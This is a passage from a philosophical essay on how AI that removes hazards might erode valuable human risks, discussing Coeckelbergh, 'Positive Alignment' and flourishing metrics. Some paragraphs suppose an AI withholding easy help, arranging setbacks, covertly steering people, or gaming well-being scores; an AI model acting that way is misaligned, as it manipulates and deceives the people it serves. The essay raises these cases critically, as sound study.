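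Generosity is a harder case. Aristotle thinks that prosperous people need someone to benefit, and if the AI already gives everybody whatever they want, Nadia may have nothing to add. This would be a serious objection if gifts served only to supply what the other person lacked. An AI could bake Sam a better birthday cake than Nadia can, but it could not give him one that Nadia had baked. Leo wants his mother to watch him swim his first length, and a more attentive spectator would be no substitute. Relational goods are therefore the hardest for automation to make redundant, because the particular person is part of the good.

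Some of the loss would still remain. People like their friends to need them for more than company. If an AI cured a nurse's patients, she might never find anything else that she did as well or that mattered as much. Line 3 of the argument is probably true of her. Her loss would entitle her to help finding other worthwhile work, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to keep the disease.

### New vulnerabilities for old

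Line 2 assumes that a sufficiently powerful AI could remove people's exposure to loss. In *Vulnerable Cyborgs* (2011), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh argues that no technology could remove all of it. Even if people one day lived in artificial bodies or as minds on computers, as some hope, they would still depend on hardware, energy and one another. Knowing that they could be destroyed would itself make them suffer. They would also care about people and things they did not control, unless they had stopped caring about anything.

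Coeckelbergh compares them to Achilles, the Greek hero who was invulnerable except for one heel. He says technology keeps creating new weak points. Antibiotics lead to resistant bacteria, and weapons that governments build for protection become a threat. He concludes that human enhancement would change our vulnerabilities without eliminating them, so people should ask which ones they want to have.

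He is surely right that nobody will become invulnerable. But he also says that even trying to reduce vulnerability overall is bound to fail, because for every disease that medicine defeats, at least one new disease appears. Lemmens (2014), in *Mark Coeckelbergh*, a review of his later book *Human Being @ Risk*, reports the even stronger claim that people's vulnerabilities increase as they struggle against them. Counting diseases is a bad way to measure vulnerability, since parents can gain new worries and still be far less likely to lose a child. Nadia would happily accept the risk of a software fault stopping her oven if it meant Leo no longer had asthma.

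Coeckelbergh's conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds to anyone worried about erosion, because he separates the question of whether people can escape vulnerability from the question of whether it has any value. A technology might replace a valuable kind of exposure with a useless one. If Nadia replaced Sam with an AI companion, she would be just as vulnerable as before, but to the decisions and finances of the company that ran it. Sam's freedom to leave was part of what made his staying worth something, whereas the company's freedom to raise its prices would add nothing she valued.

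An AI that protects people well could also be lost through bad luck. If people came to rely on it for their health, income and safety, it would be a new external good, like friends and wealth. Its owners might go bankrupt, a government might seize it, or an update might change what it did. Ruan and colleagues mention a newspaper report about a woman in love with ChatGPT. About once a week, her companion reached the limit of its memory and forgot her, and she grieved each time as if they had broken up. A lapse would be more dangerous for people who depended on an AI for insulin.

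The new risk would also affect everyone at once. Suppose that a region has a thousand bakeries, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of closing in any year, independently of the others. About ten will close each year, and the rest can feed everyone. Now suppose that one AI runs them all and has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. The average is still ten closures a year, but now all thousand bakeries close together, on average once a century, and nobody has bread. Nadia's neighbours could not help her then, because they would have none either.

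This gives people a reason to keep some skills they no longer need every day, and to depend on several separate systems instead of one. Nadia might bake without the AI one week in ten, as pilots practise landing by hand. She would be accepting a small exposure to loss now so that a larger one did less damage later, a reason that doesn't depend on the fragility thesis.

### Could an AI tell a valuable risk from a mere hazard?

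An AI that removed hazards and left people's choices alone would erode these goods very little, but it would have to tell the two apart. Leo's asthma is only a hazard. The chance that the bakery will fail is part of a project that Nadia values. Ines's climb is the hardest case, because she has chosen a danger that kills one climber in fifty.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, come closest to addressing the question in *Positive Alignment*. They argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and goals, has concentrated on preventing harm, and that AI should also actively support flourishing. They say a good life may include "struggle, moral conflict, identity formation and sometimes even suffering".

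They propose following people over long periods to see whether an AI acts as a scaffold for growth or as a crutch. One measure, "scaffolded success", is whether the AI helps someone finish a task while building the skills to do it, or at least oversee it, without help. This measure would work well for Nadia if she wanted to understand her own accounts, but it would make no sense for Leo, who doesn't need to learn to breathe without his medicine. An AI that applied it to everything might class a cure as a crutch, so it would first have to know which abilities a person had reason to want.

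Another of their suggestions is to track people's resilience. This is a sensible way to check whether an AI is making people helpless, but a risky goal, because people show resilience only when something has gone wrong. An AI that took the fragility thesis too far might try to increase resilience by withholding help it could easily give, or even by arranging a few setbacks. It would then be covertly steering people towards danger instead of away from it, and could do more harm than an AI that didn't consider the thesis at all.

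Laukkonen and colleagues insist that people should decide for themselves what the AI helps them become, and this is the best protection against both mistakes. In simple cases the AI could ask. Nadia would tell it to cure Leo, to leave the bakery to her, and not to interfere with Sam. Asking does not always work. A six-year-old cannot answer for himself, and Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that people misjudge what will be good for them. They also ask when, if ever, an AI may resist what people want now for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, but they leave the question open.

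Ruan and colleagues propose that societies judge AI by how much it contributes to physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Their "Return on Flourishing" weighs how much an intervention adds to flourishing, compared with what would have happened without it, against its costs and risks. Measures like this should be good at finding hazards. They would detect a fall in childhood asthma, and might also show that a popular companion app was leaving people with fewer friends.

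The scores would be a much worse guide to which risks are worth taking. A failed bakery would lower Nadia's financial score, and a divorce would lower several scores at once, so an AI that tried to maximise the scores would have a reason to talk people out of starting businesses and getting married. The scores could also be the same whether Nadia had earned her customers or the AI had secretly sent them. Comparing her scores with what they would have been without the AI does not help, because the secret steering might well raise them. Ruan and colleagues are aware that people and machines can chase a measure at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. The bakery example shows why they are right to say explicitly that they are not offering a ready-made goal for an AI to maximise.

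They also propose safeguards so that a gain in one kind of well-being cannot make up for an unacceptable loss in another. These would rightly stop a government from trading some people's health for other people's income. Applied to a single life, they could forbid Ines's climb, since no amount of joy on the summit would make up for a serious danger to her health. The safeguards are therefore better suited to what institutions do to people than to what people choose for themselves.

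Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, deal with a narrower problem, the risks of chatbots that talk as if they cared. One common response is to restrict such talk for everybody. They object that this also removes the comfort some isolated people get from it, and may only drive users to less careful services. The other response is to apply special rules to groups such as children and the old. They object that no list of groups is complete, and that people can become vulnerable within a few months, after a divorce or a lost job.

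They would have an AI respond to the situation instead, looking at the user's state, the subject of the conversation, how the relationship is developing and the design of the service. The signs of trouble include distress when the chatbot is unavailable and declarations that no one else matters. This improves on fixed labels because the protection can end when the situation does. But it only estimates how likely harm is, and a likely harm may still be worth risking. Ines's safety really is under threat on the mountain, but the AI can't decide from that alone whether to help her plan the route. Nadia would also be distressed if Sam disappeared for a week, and nobody should want to make her care less about Sam to prevent that.

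AI companies have also begun to publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and Laukkonen and colleagues discuss two of them. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, sets out whose instructions take priority when the company, an app's developer and the user give conflicting ones. An update in December 2025 added broader directives about character, such as being curious and warm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, issued in January 2026, is about eighty pages long and relies more on ethical reasoning than on lists of forbidden actions. Laukkonen and colleagues think both documents already describe good character as well as restrictions. They want future versions to include specific goals for flourishing, and to specify which kinds of well-being a model should support and how it should balance different ideas of a good life.

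Good character would help a model with Nadia, whose wishes are clear. It does not settle what to do about Ines, because one warm friend might check her equipment and another might beg her not to go. Unlike a fixed rule about dangerous sports, a model that reasons about each case could take into account that Ines has trained for ten years and that the porter who carries her tent is there only because he needs the money. But Ines could plan around a rule, as Yudkowsky would want, more easily than around a judgement that might change next week. A model that millions of people consult could also make the same mistake about all of them, whereas a friend who misjudges Ines affects only one climb.
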